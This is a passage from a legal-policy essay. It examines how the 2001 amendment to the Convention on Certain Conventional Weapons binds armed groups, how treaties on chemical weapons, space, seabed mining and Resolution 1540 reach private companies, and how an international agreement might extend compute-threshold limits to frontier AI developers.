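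Human Rights Watch documented at least 18 attacks with incendiary weapons between 5 June and 10 August 2016, several of them on opposition-held parts of Aleppo and Idlib. It attributed them to the joint Syrian and Russian operation but could not always tell whose aircraft had dropped the bombs. In June, a Russian state television channel broadcast pictures of an attack aircraft at Russia's base in Syria with what appeared to be incendiary cluster bombs under its wings. The pictures are strong evidence that Russia had not given up incendiary weapons, though they do not prove that a Russian pilot dropped one on a town.

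In a December 2015 letter to Human Rights Watch, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, attributed the humanitarian harm from incendiary weapons in Syria to their "improper use". Russia did not claim that the protocol was irrelevant there. Governments that break a rule often acknowledge it in this way, which helps to preserve it as law but did not protect anyone in Aleppo.

### Whether the amendment caused any restraint

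The best evidence that the amendment had an effect would be a change in conduct after a state accepted it. Nobody seems to have systematically compared conduct before and after acceptance, and for most of the weapons the comparison would show little. There is no well-documented case, before or since 2001, of an army or armed group using blinding lasers or undetectable fragments in a civil war.

Russia is one of the few states whose conduct before and after accepting the extension can be usefully compared, because it fought insurgents both before and after its acceptance in 2007. Evidence from Syria suggests that acceptance did not stop Russia from using incendiary bombs in its operations. However, this is only one case, attribution is disputed, and Russia was fighting abroad alongside an ally that was free to use them.

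Islamic State's fighting in Iraq and Syria comes close to a natural experiment on whether the extension changed how armed groups behave. Iraq joined the Convention, accepted the amendment and took on the mines protocol in September 2014, so from March 2015 the treaty bound the group in Mosul but not in Raqqa. Islamic State left enormous numbers of improvised mines and booby-traps in both cities, and the duty that Iraq's government had accepted on the group's behalf had no visible effect. However, its leaders rejected international law as such, and a less extreme group might have behaved differently.

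Armed groups that have changed their use of weapons have usually done so because of a promise of their own, such as a deed of commitment, or a bargain with the enemy. In March 2015, for example, the Colombian government and the FARC guerrillas agreed to clear mines together while they were still negotiating an end to their war. The two sides then worked in the same minefield at El Orejón in Antioquia, where the FARC helped to find the mines. The protocol had already required the group for fifteen years to keep records of its minefields and to help with clearance after the fighting, but the negotiations seem to have secured cooperation that this duty had not.

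The Convention produces little evidence of whether its parties comply. They agreed in 2006 to report on how they carry out their obligations, but the reports cover matters such as training and legislation, and nobody has to account for a particular attack. Violations are also far easier to observe than compliance. Human Rights Watch can document a burnt apartment block, but a strike that an air force lawyer rejected during planning leaves no public trace. If the amendment has restrained anyone, it has most likely done so through such legal reviews, in professional armed forces that check their targets against their treaties. The American reservation of 2009 is indirect evidence for this, since a government that expected to ignore Protocol III would have had little reason to negotiate an exception with its Senate.

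## Ways for a treaty to reach private companies

Paragraph 3 of amended Article 1 is an example of direct binding because it places a duty on the armed group itself. A treaty can instead create a duty of control, which requires the state to prevent and punish prohibited acts by private persons under its jurisdiction. Treaties that affect companies mostly use duties of control.

An oil company in a country at civil war might hire a security firm whose guards lay unmarked mines along a pipeline. Paragraph 3 binds the firm only if it is organised enough, and fights enough, to count as a party to the conflict. A firm that only guards a pipeline would seldom meet that test. Under a duty of control, the state must forbid such mine-laying and prosecute anyone who does it, whether or not the firm is a party. But this duty achieves little if the state has no police or judges left in the area.

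### Article 7 ter

The 2001 conference had both methods before it. The United Nations record includes a South African proposal for two new articles in the Convention. Article 7 bis provided for meetings of the parties and national reports. Article 7 ter dealt with compliance, in four paragraphs:

1. Each party would take all appropriate steps, including legislation, to prevent and suppress violations "by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control".
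2. Those steps would include criminal penalties for anyone who broke the rules in connection with an armed conflict and wilfully killed or seriously injured civilians.
3. Each party would make its armed forces issue suitable instructions and train their personnel.
4. The parties would consult each other, directly or through the UN Secretary-General, about problems in interpreting or applying the rules.

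South Africa took this text from Article 14 of Amended Protocol II, the mines protocol. In the ICRC edition of the treaty, Article 14 has almost the same wording, but it covers only that protocol, while Article 7 ter would have covered the Convention and all its protocols.

The first paragraph would oblige a government to act against anyone on territory it controls, whatever their nationality, and against its own nationals abroad as far as its law applies to them. The second paragraph, which covers prosecution, is much narrower. If a manufacturer sold blinding lasers to a rebel group, the government would have a general duty to suppress the violation, but it would not have to prosecute unless somebody had wilfully killed or injured civilians. The article also does not specify whether "persons" includes companies, which some legal systems cannot convict of a crime.

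A treaty can use both methods, as Amended Protocol II does. Its scope clause binds each party to a conflict, and its Article 14 requires governments to punish offenders. Article 7 ter would have applied both methods to the whole Convention. Without it, neither the amendment nor Protocol III expressly requires a state to prosecute anyone who uses incendiary weapons unlawfully.

### Why the proposal failed

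The conference never formally rejected Article 7 ter but, as Boese reported, put off all the compliance proposals.

No delegation attacked the article's content in the plenary debates. Australia called the South African text a desirable outcome, and New Zealand preferred it as a light regime. Brazil offered to sponsor a consultation mechanism based on Articles 13 and 14 of the mines protocol. Israel was worried about intrusive verification but was more favourable to applying parts of those two articles to the other protocols. China, India and Pakistan could hardly call the duties unacceptable in principle, since they had already accepted them for mines.

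The most likely reason for the failure is that delegations discussed the article together with two more demanding proposals. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Working Paper on Compliance* (2002), which the group's chairman compiled after the conference, presents all three. The European Union wanted a commission or committee of experts to establish the facts of an alleged violation. The United States proposed an optional annex to the mines protocol, under which ten experts could arrive on 72 hours' notice and stay for up to two weeks. An inquiry would go ahead unless two thirds of the parties voting opposed it.

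Most of the recorded objections concern mechanisms of this kind. Pakistan feared that adding a compliance annex to the mines protocol so soon would deter states from joining, and Japan worried about the cost. Cummings, the American delegate, acknowledged that many delegations saw no need for "a compliance regime of any kind". Because the delegations decided by consensus, a government that disliked inspections could block the whole subject without explaining what was wrong with South Africa's milder text.

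The proposal also came late. South Africa's first version is dated 25 September 2001, eleven weeks before the conference opened, whereas the United States had submitted its amendment on scope in December 2000.

Governments continued to discuss the article for five more years. According to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Discussion Paper on Compliance* (2004), the South African and European proposals had gained broad support by then, and the United States had withdrawn its own in 2003. South Africa resubmitted its articles in August 2004, in its *CCW Framework Convention* (2004). The Group's *Compliance* (2005), a chairman's paper of July 2005, proposed Article 7 ter unchanged and added a committee to examine complaints against states that chose to accept its authority. The paper proposed amending the Convention, which seemed the most appropriate method given an opinion from the UN's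 Legal Counsel.

An amendment proved too hard to agree on, and in October 2006 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the President-designate on the Issue of Compliance* (2006) advised that a conference decision would be easier. The CCW Third Review Conference's *Draft Decision on Compliance* (2006) repeats most of Article 7 ter in weaker form. It says that states "will" take steps against violations, where the South African text had "shall", and it calls for criminal penalties only "where necessary". The draft also sets up a pool of experts, but a government may consult them only about its own obligations, not about another state's conduct.

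UN Geneva's *CCW Third Review Conference Adopts Final Declaration and Agrees* (2006) records that the conference established a compliance mechanism that November. UNODA's summary in *CCW Compliance Mechanism* still includes laws and other measures to prevent and suppress violations.

A conference decision needed no ratification, and under the draft it would apply immediately to every party, including those, like Pakistan, that never accepted the 2001 amendment. But it would not amend the treaty, so a government that ignored it would be breaking a political commitment but probably not a legal one.

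### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the most developed duty of control. Its drafters had to deal with companies because ordinary industry uses many of the same substances as weapons makers. Manufacturers make common plastics with phosgene, which killed large numbers of soldiers in the First World War. Thiodiglycol, from which a chemist can make mustard gas, is also a solvent for inks and dyes.

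Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. "Legal persons" includes companies, which settles the point Article 7 ter left open. Each party must pass criminal laws to enforce this prohibition and extend them to its nationals abroad. These laws can close a gap in domestic law. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo underground in March 1995, Japan had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, and making sarin was not in itself a crime there.

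For example, a company whose plant produces more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must report this to a national authority, which declares it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. If the site produces more than 200 tonnes a year, the OPCW may send inspectors. They give the government 120 hours' notice and normally stay no longer than a day. They compare what they see with the declaration and look for signs of more dangerous chemicals.

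A company deals with international inspectors, but its obligations come from national law. The government owes the OPCW access to the company's plant, and it needs a statute or a warrant to make an unwilling owner let the inspectors in.

Punishment depends on national law too, as an American case shows. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had had an affair with her husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover such a local crime, and prosecutors could not convict her under the treaty itself.

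### Private spacecraft

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies as well. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 settled the dispute by allowing companies to operate under state responsibility. Under Article VI, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The company's activities require the state's "authorization and continuing supervision".

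This goes further than a duty to pass and enforce laws. On the usual reading, the company's conduct counts as the state's own, so the state cannot excuse itself by showing that it supervised the company carefully.

In January 2018 the Californian company Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites' radio transmissions, had refused permission because it doubted that tracking systems could follow such small objects. Swarm later paid $900,000 in a settlement with the Commission under American law, but the United States was responsible to other countries for the launch.

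Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space, arranges the launch or provides the site must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. Governments therefore have a strong financial reason to license operators carefully and make them buy insurance. American law can require a launch company to carry up to $500 million of insurance against third-party claims.

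### Deep-sea mining contractors

The rules for mining the seabed beyond national jurisdiction require states to control companies and also place obligations on the companies themselves. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company needs a state that is party to the Convention to sponsor it. The company must have that state's nationality or be under the effective control of the state or its nationals. It then signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, whose members are the parties to the Convention.

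The contract makes the company answerable to the International Seabed Authority, which can inspect its operations, fine it and, for serious and persistent violations, suspend or end its rights. The company may also bring a case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. A mining company agrees to the contract because it has no other way to obtain rights under the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Rebels have no such contract or court, and paragraph 3 of the weapons convention's amended Article 1 binds them whether they agree or not.

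The sponsoring state's share of the responsibility was less clear. Nauru, a Pacific island state with a population of about ten thousand, sponsored a mining company in 2008 and then worried that an accident could cost more than the country could pay. The Authority asked the Chamber for advice at Nauru's suggestion, and the Chamber answered unanimously on 1 February 2011.

It held that the state's responsibility to ensure compliance is a duty of due diligence. The state must use adequate means and do its utmost to make the contractor comply, but it does not have to guarantee success. It must adopt and enforce laws and regulations; a private agreement with the contractor is not enough. The required standard rises with the risk of the activity and can change as scientific knowledge improves. The state also has some duties of its own, such as applying a precautionary approach and making sure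 the contractor assesses environmental effects.

A sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in these duties and the failure caused damage. If it did everything required and the contractor cannot pay, the victims may receive nothing. The Chamber recognised this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

The judges declined to set a generally lower standard for developing countries, reasoning that companies would otherwise register in whichever states had the lightest duties, as shipowners do with flags of convenience. The reasoning is sound, but it means Nauru has the same basic duty as Germany to supervise machinery several kilometres under the sea.

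### Resolution 1540

All these treaties bind only the states that join them. In 2004 the UN Security Council avoided that limit by using its power under Chapter VII of the UN Charter to make decisions that every UN member must carry out.

The immediate cause was a private trade in nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had sold centrifuge designs and parts to Libya, Iran and North Korea through businessmen and workshops in several countries. A Malaysian engineering company made thousands of parts for the Libyan order and said it had not known their purpose. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010.

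Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, requires all states to deny support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against such attempts, protect dangerous materials and control exports. A Council committee receives reports and arranges help, but it cannot prosecute a company or punish a government. The resolution expressly leaves the existing treaties on these weapons unchanged.

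India and Pakistan objected before the vote that the Security Council was legislating. The UN Charter gives the Council power to deal with threats to peace, which had usually meant a particular war or crisis, but here it was setting general rules with no end date. Fifteen governments, five of them with vetoes, were creating duties for 191 UN members. India and Pakistan had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had special reason to resist new nuclear obligations they had not negotiated.

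Supporters answered that a treaty would take years, and that smugglers would move to the states that stayed out. The Council had also set a precedent in September 2001, when it ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Pakistan voted for the resolution in the end, and more than 180 governments have since reported on what they have done to carry it out. Their cooperation has largely settled whether the resolution binds states. The objection to how the Council made it remains serious, because a government cannot withdraw from such a resolution and any permanent member can veto its repeal.

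### The four models compared

| Model | Who commits the international breach? | Who can punish the company? | If the state is weak | If the state is not a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | A state that fails to legislate, enforce, declare or admit inspectors | National courts | Inspectors provide a partial check | No treaty duties, but restrictions on trade |
| Outer space | The state, even for the company's conduct | National regulators and courts | The state remains responsible but may be unable to pay | No treaty duties |
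| Deep-sea mining | The contractor breaks its contract; the state is in breach if it lacks due diligence | The Authority and the sponsoring state | The Authority can still act against the contractor | The state cannot sponsor a contractor |
| Resolution 1540 | A state that fails to adopt or enforce the required controls | National courts | A committee arranges assistance | No treaty to join; all UN members have the duties |

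The models differ most when a company deceives a competent regulator. The state is still responsible under the space treaty. It has probably met its duties of control under the chemical weapons treaty and Resolution 1540 if it had proper laws and enforced them. In deep-sea mining, only the contractor is in breach.

A treaty that makes a state answer for everything its companies do gives the state the strongest reason to supervise them, but the government may then refuse to license useful activities or decide not to join. A duty of due diligence is easier for governments to accept, but an injured country must then prove what the regulator should have done, and most of the evidence will be in the regulator's files.

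A weak state is a problem for all four models. Only the seabed system lets an international body penalise a company directly, and this works because the Authority grants the rights the company wants. OPCW inspectors can report a violation but cannot fine the plant's owner.

When a government has lost control of territory, binding a rebel group directly has an advantage in theory, because the group's duties do not depend on the government's ability to enforce them. Companies, unlike rebels, usually need bank accounts, enforceable contracts and a legal right to their property, all of which depend on a working state. A duty on states to control private actors therefore works better for companies than for rebels, provided that the states where the companies operate are willing to exercise that control.

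Companies can also move to states outside a treaty more easily than rebels can, which makes those states a greater problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this partly by generally barring its parties, since 2000, from trading with non-parties in the group of chemicals that includes thiodiglycol. The American chemical industry supported ratification in 1997 partly because it did not want to lose export sales.

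The seabed system has weaker protection. In April 2025 a subsidiary of The Metals Company, the Canadian group that owns Nauru's contractor, applied to the American government for permission to mine the international seabed. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention and has its own mining statute, passed in 1980. The Convention forbids its parties to recognise rights to minerals extracted outside the Authority's system. That could make the metal harder to sell or process in member countries, but only if their governments turn it away.

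## Bringing private AI developers within a treaty

Governments have already negotiated one binding treaty on artificial intelligence, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. They could not agree on how it should treat companies, so they let each party choose. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

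### Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention

Article 3 of the Council of Europe (2024) convention requires each party to apply it to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf, such as a firm that runs a welfare system under a government contract. For all other private actors, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose, and declare how it will do so. It can either apply the convention's main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

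The second option requires very little. The explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) is not an authoritative interpretation, but it shows what the drafters had in mind. According to the report, the duty is binding, but a government may fulfil it without new legislation, through administrative or even voluntary measures. A government could presumably comply by encouraging its companies to adopt a code of conduct.

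The European Union and eleven states outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations. The United States wanted the treaty to cover public bodies and let each party decide whether to cover companies, while the European Commission wanted companies covered from the start. The December 2023 negotiating draft in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still has bracketed alternatives in its preamble, five months before the Council adopted the final text. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes how the treaty covers public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

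The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national legislators, regretted that the draft AI treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, a report by the AI policy advocacy group CAIDP, describes this as a potentially significant loophole. The criticism seems fair, since it is odd for a treaty to regulate a town council's chatbot more strictly than the company that built the underlying model.

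The compromise is still reasonably defensible. Every party has some duty regarding the private sector, must state publicly how it will meet it, and must report on what it has done within two years of joining. The drafters also expected governments that chose the weaker option to move beyond it as their own regulation developed. The United States signed on the first day, and would probably not have done so if the treaty had imposed full obligations on American companies. But it has not ratified the treaty, so the concession has not yet placed it under any obligation.

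Another part of Article 3 may matter more for developers of the most advanced models. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot* that the most capable models are often unreleased. It is unclear whether a company has made a model available for use if only its own engineers can use it. Until it has, even a party that applies every chapter to companies may have no duty to supervise the model's training. The convention also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security.

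The convention also has no special rules for powerful general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention did so without taking on any obligation aimed at such models.

### Three declarations and one ratification

Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification by October 2026, that of the European Union on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, so it is not yet in force. If four more signatories, including three members, ratified before the end of December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

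The same list has three declarations on private actors. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The European Union will use its 2024 AI Act to do the same for companies that market or use AI systems in the Union. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have not yet made a declaration and can wait until they ratify.

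China, one of the two countries where companies do most frontier development, did not take part in the negotiations and can join only by invitation. Under Article 31, the Council's Committee of Ministers may invite it only after the convention is in force and every party has consented.

Amending the AI convention would be harder than amending the weapons convention in 2001. Under Article 28, the Committee of Ministers must approve the text, and the amendment takes effect only once all parties have accepted it. A small foreign ministry that neglected the paperwork, as several evidently did with the 2001 amendment, could delay the change for every party.

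Governments have two easier ways to extend the convention's rules to companies. A party can strengthen its own declaration at any time, much as France once promised to apply the weapons protocols in civil wars before any treaty required it. The preamble also refers to "further instruments" on specific issues, and willing states could put rules for developers into one of those.

### Proposals for limiting frontier AI

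The Council's convention was never meant to stop anyone from training a model. Proposals to do that have multiplied since 2025, and *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that warnings from the industry's own leaders call for urgent international regulation. Most of the detailed proposals identify the developers they cover by the computing those developers use. This is a substitute for regulating what a model can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training it.

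Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written the fullest draft. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which holds that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Their draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs:

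- Below 10²² operations, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the training in writing before it starts.
- Above 10²⁴, training is forbidden. For models that already existed before the agreement, further training above 10²³ is also forbidden.

The upper limit is slightly below what DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used for a leading model in 2024.

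A second test in the draft concerns hardware. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. By the authors' calculation, 16 such chips would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer who stayed below the hardware limit could hardly exceed the training limit in a useful time.

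The draft places all these obligations on states. Each party agrees not to conduct forbidden training and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Companies can still own their chips and data centres, though the owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a larger monitored site and use it remotely. The proposal cites the American law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for restricting industry like this. It also cites the blinding lasers protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as a precedent for banning a technology before anyone has used it, while noting that the protocol does not ban testing such lasers.

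*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) relies more on licences and trade. Governments would require companies to give notice of very large training runs, and later to obtain approval. An international agency would certify that each state's rules were adequate, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Belfield expects such rules to affect only five to ten of the largest companies, and treats 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the main national rules with that threshold, a 2023 American executive order, which shows why one might want a treaty behind such rules.

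*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a third plan, which also uses a computing threshold to trigger oversight. An international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover private and public developers, and civilian and military models, according to the authors' summary of the paper, *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

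| Proposal | What brings a developer within it | Who has the treaty duties | What happens to states that stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²² operations, or chips equal to more than 16 H100s | States | No supply of AI chips, and possibly sanctions or force |
| Belfield | Very large training runs, at first about 10²⁶ operations | States, which license companies | No imports of advanced chips |
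| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Training above a computing threshold | States, with institutes that can pause a developer | Not central to the plan |

None of the three adopts the 2001 amendment's rule that binds the non-state side directly. Under all three, a company that broke the limits would be breaking its own country's law, and that country would answer to the other parties.

All three plans depend on checking how companies use their chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that such international proposals rely on tools that do not yet exist in reliable enough form, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) adds that computing thresholds assume AI infrastructure will stay civilian, identifiable and stable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier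 (Part II)*, are more hopeful, arguing that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

The missing tools are less of an obstacle at the largest sites. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access, and expect good built-in controls to take another two to five years. They think intelligence services could find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-class chips, but that clusters below about 100 would be hard to find. A treaty with a threshold near the frontier could therefore start sooner than one that covered every 17-chip cluster.

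### Amended Article 1 rewritten for developers

Suppose that a treaty limits only the AI projects that governments run, and its parties now want to extend it to companies. A clause modelled on amended Article 1 might have these seven paragraphs:

1. The treaty continues to apply to government projects.
2. It also applies to any training above a stated number of operations, and to any connected group of chips above a stated capacity, whoever owns them. It does not apply to smaller work.
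3. Each party shall prohibit and prevent breaches by persons and companies under its jurisdiction or control.
4. Nothing in the treaty affects a party's responsibility to protect its national security by lawful means.
5. No party may invoke the treaty to justify intervening in another state.
6. Compliance with the treaty does not release a developer from any other law.
7. Later protocols cover private developers unless they expressly provide otherwise.

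The threshold in paragraph 2 would be easier to apply than the one for armed conflict, because a company has to estimate the size of a training run before paying for it. But unlike the *Tadić* test, a numerical threshold goes out of date. Better algorithms and data let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a strict limit may be loose a year later. Scher and colleagues propose that the head of their technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would last thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve it.

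Defining the threshold by capability would avoid that problem, but governments would argue over the wording. Bello describes an American executive order of September 2026 that gives "super intelligence" the same meaning "artificial intelligence" already had. A treaty that used the term in this sense would also cover simple systems such as spam filters.

Paragraph 3 departs furthest from the 2001 text, which binds "each party to the conflict". Companies, unlike rebels, mostly obey the state they operate in. If a treaty member has working courts and passes the necessary law, its developers have a duty they can't ignore, and a second duty under international law would add little. The second duty might help where a government joined the treaty but never passed that law, since judges in some countries can apply a treaty directly. That gain is fairly small, given that companies and many governments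 would oppose the clause.

The larger gap concerns developers in states that stay outside the treaty. The 2001 wording covers armed groups only in the territory of a party, so an AI treaty that copied it would not cover these developers.

Unlike most armed groups, a developer can also operate in two countries at once. Suppose a company has its head office in a party to the treaty and rents chips over the internet in a country outside it. The party can forbid the training because the company is under its jurisdiction, but its inspectors can't enter the data centre. If a company based outside the treaty rents chips inside a party, that party can control the chips but not the company's head office. Paragraph 3 should therefore cover data-centre operators as well as developers. If a company moves both its head office and its computing outside the treaty, the parties can reach it only through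 its suppliers.

A company could relocate quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take twelve. The company would still need chips for its new data centre. Belfield stresses that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, so the parties could make relocation very difficult if those suppliers were under their jurisdiction. Rebels who want to lay mines don't depend on so few suppliers, because they can make mines from fertiliser.

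The sovereignty clause would need more careful drafting. The 2001 text reassured governments that they could still keep order, but the Council of Europe's convention goes much further and excludes national defence altogether. Such an exemption would be dangerous in a treaty on frontier models, since the same chips can train a model for a bank or for an army. A government could take its leading developer's whole project outside the rules by awarding it a defence contract. Draft paragraph 4 therefore only preserves a responsibility and does not exempt defence. It also uses "lawful" in place of the 2001 text's "legitimate", a word Russia and Sweden disagreed over.

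The 2001 amendment's non-intervention clause, which bars any state from using the treaty as a reason to intervene, conflicts most sharply with the existing proposals. Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows a party to sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, even in a state that never joined, if there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that parties need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so.

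Scher and colleagues would answer that a single success anywhere could kill everyone, so no party can safely leave a reckless developer alone, whereas other countries can survive a breach in which rebels drop an incendiary bomb. If they are right about the danger, copying the 2001 clause unchanged would defeat the purpose of the agreement. But Article XII has a serious legal weakness. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and it is very doubtful that training a model counts as one. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it. Refusing to sell chips raises neither problem, and the draft paragraph 5 would not prevent it.

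Legal status, the subject of paragraph 6, hardly matters for developers. A company already has legal personality, and nobody thinks that regulating it raises its standing, whereas governments feared that weapon rules would raise the standing of rebels. Microsoft signed a framework cooperation agreement with the Council of Europe (2026) on AI and human rights, and nobody took it for a state as a result. TheNEAREST equivalent risk is that a developer might treat compliance as proof of safety and cite it when sued, which is why the draft paragraph deals with liability.

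So the obstacle that delayed the weapons rules for two decades is almost absent with private AI developers. Governments are reluctant for other reasons, chiefly the fear of losing an industry to a rival, and a clause on legal status will not ease that fear.

Paragraph 7 is the easiest to improve. The 2001 version set no clear default for new protocols, such as one on autonomous weapons. An AI treaty could set one in a single sentence if the parties agree on it before they start arguing about a particular protocol.

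Developers would also have access to the negotiations, which no armed group had in 2001. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part in the Council of Europe's talks as observers, although governments did much of the drafting in closed meetings. Negotiators need people who know how companies train models, and the companies employ most of them. But these experts can argue for a threshold just above their employer's next project. Finke expects companies to put great effort into meeting any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not that serves the condition's purpose. A developer could, for example, solve the safety problems on an official list without making its models much safer.

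### Developers that outgrow their hosts

All of this assumes a government can control the companies on its territory. Some developers may become too large or too technically advanced for that. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts of power, roughly the demand of a city of a million people, after investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Few countries could match that spending, and a regulator with a handful of engineers could hardly check what such a company reported. If the state could not enforce its laws on such a developer, the developer would resemble an armed group in the one respect that led governments to bind rebels directly.

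The comparison between armed groups and AI developers is limited because a government can control developers more easily. A guerrilla force can live off the land and move at night, but a five-gigawatt data centre can't be hidden or moved, and it needs power lines, cooling water, spare parts and customers who can pay by bank transfer. A government that understands almost nothing about machine learning can still have the site disconnected, and international inspectors could supply the expertise it lacks, as they already do in the chemical industry. A duty placed directly on the company would not make up for a government's lack of control or expertise unless somebody outside the country could enforce it.

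A government that can supervise a developer but does not want to is harder to deal with. It may depend on the company for tax revenue, or its army may depend on the company's models. Binding the developer directly would again achieve little, because the government that refuses to act also controls the local courts and police. It would be more useful to follow the rules for deep-sea mining, under which a company accepts international duties by contract because it wants something in return. Chip-exporting states could sell only to developers that had agreed to outside inspection, whether or not their own government approved.

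In an extreme case, a developer might use its own AI systems to defy the state by force. If the fighting were intense enough, the company could become a party to an internal armed conflict. The ICRC's 2025 commentary accepts this possibility for companies in general. The weapons Convention might then bind the company as it would any rebel group. The wording of a treaty on AI training seems unlikely to stop such a company.

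### Seventy acceptances and a fifth of the computing

The number of states that accept an AI amendment could be very misleading. In a hypothetical treaty with 100 parties, 70 accept an amendment that extends it to private developers, the same share as the depositary counts for the 2001 amendment. State A and State B both refuse. State A hosts 45 per cent of the world's frontier computing, meaning the chips that can train the most advanced models, and State B hosts 35 per cent.

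Each state that accepts an amendment is bound separately, so the amendment applies only in the seventy. The most it can cover is the computing outside A and B:

100 − 45 − 35 = 20 per cent.

The seventy would host the full remaining 20 per cent only if the other 28 parties that did not accept, and all states outside the treaty, hosted none. If that 20 per cent were spread evenly over the other 98 parties, the seventy would host only about 14 per cent. Companies could also move some of that share to A or B.

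The same 70 per cent meant much more in the weapons Convention, because each state's acceptance can protect people in its own civil wars. A dangerous AI model may harm people outside the country that hosts its developer, so a state with no frontier computing gains little by accepting an AI treaty if A and B refuse.

The parties could guard against this by having the amendment enter into force only when, for example, twenty states have accepted it and those states together host at least 75 per cent of the world's frontier computing. Any state that hosts more than 25 per cent could then block the amendment alone.

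| Rule for entry into force | Result if A and B both refuse | Who can block the amendment alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 acceptances, as in 2001 | In force for 70 states, with at most 20 per cent of computing | Nobody |
| 20 acceptances and 50 per cent of computing | Not in force | Nobody |
| 20 acceptances and 60 per cent of computing | Not in force | A |
| 20 acceptances and 75 per cent of computing | Not in force | A and B |
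| Every party, as in the Council of Europe's convention | Not in force | Any of the 100 |

Like the two-thirds rule for the nuclear amendment, a high requirement reassures governments that they will not act alone. It also guarantees that the AI amendment will matter if it takes effect. The drawback is that seventy willing states have no binding rules until A and B agree, and each of the two can demand something in return for its consent. Scher and colleagues openly accept this concentration of power. Their draft lets the United States and China amend the whole agreement by consensus, and the change binds the other parties without their acceptance.

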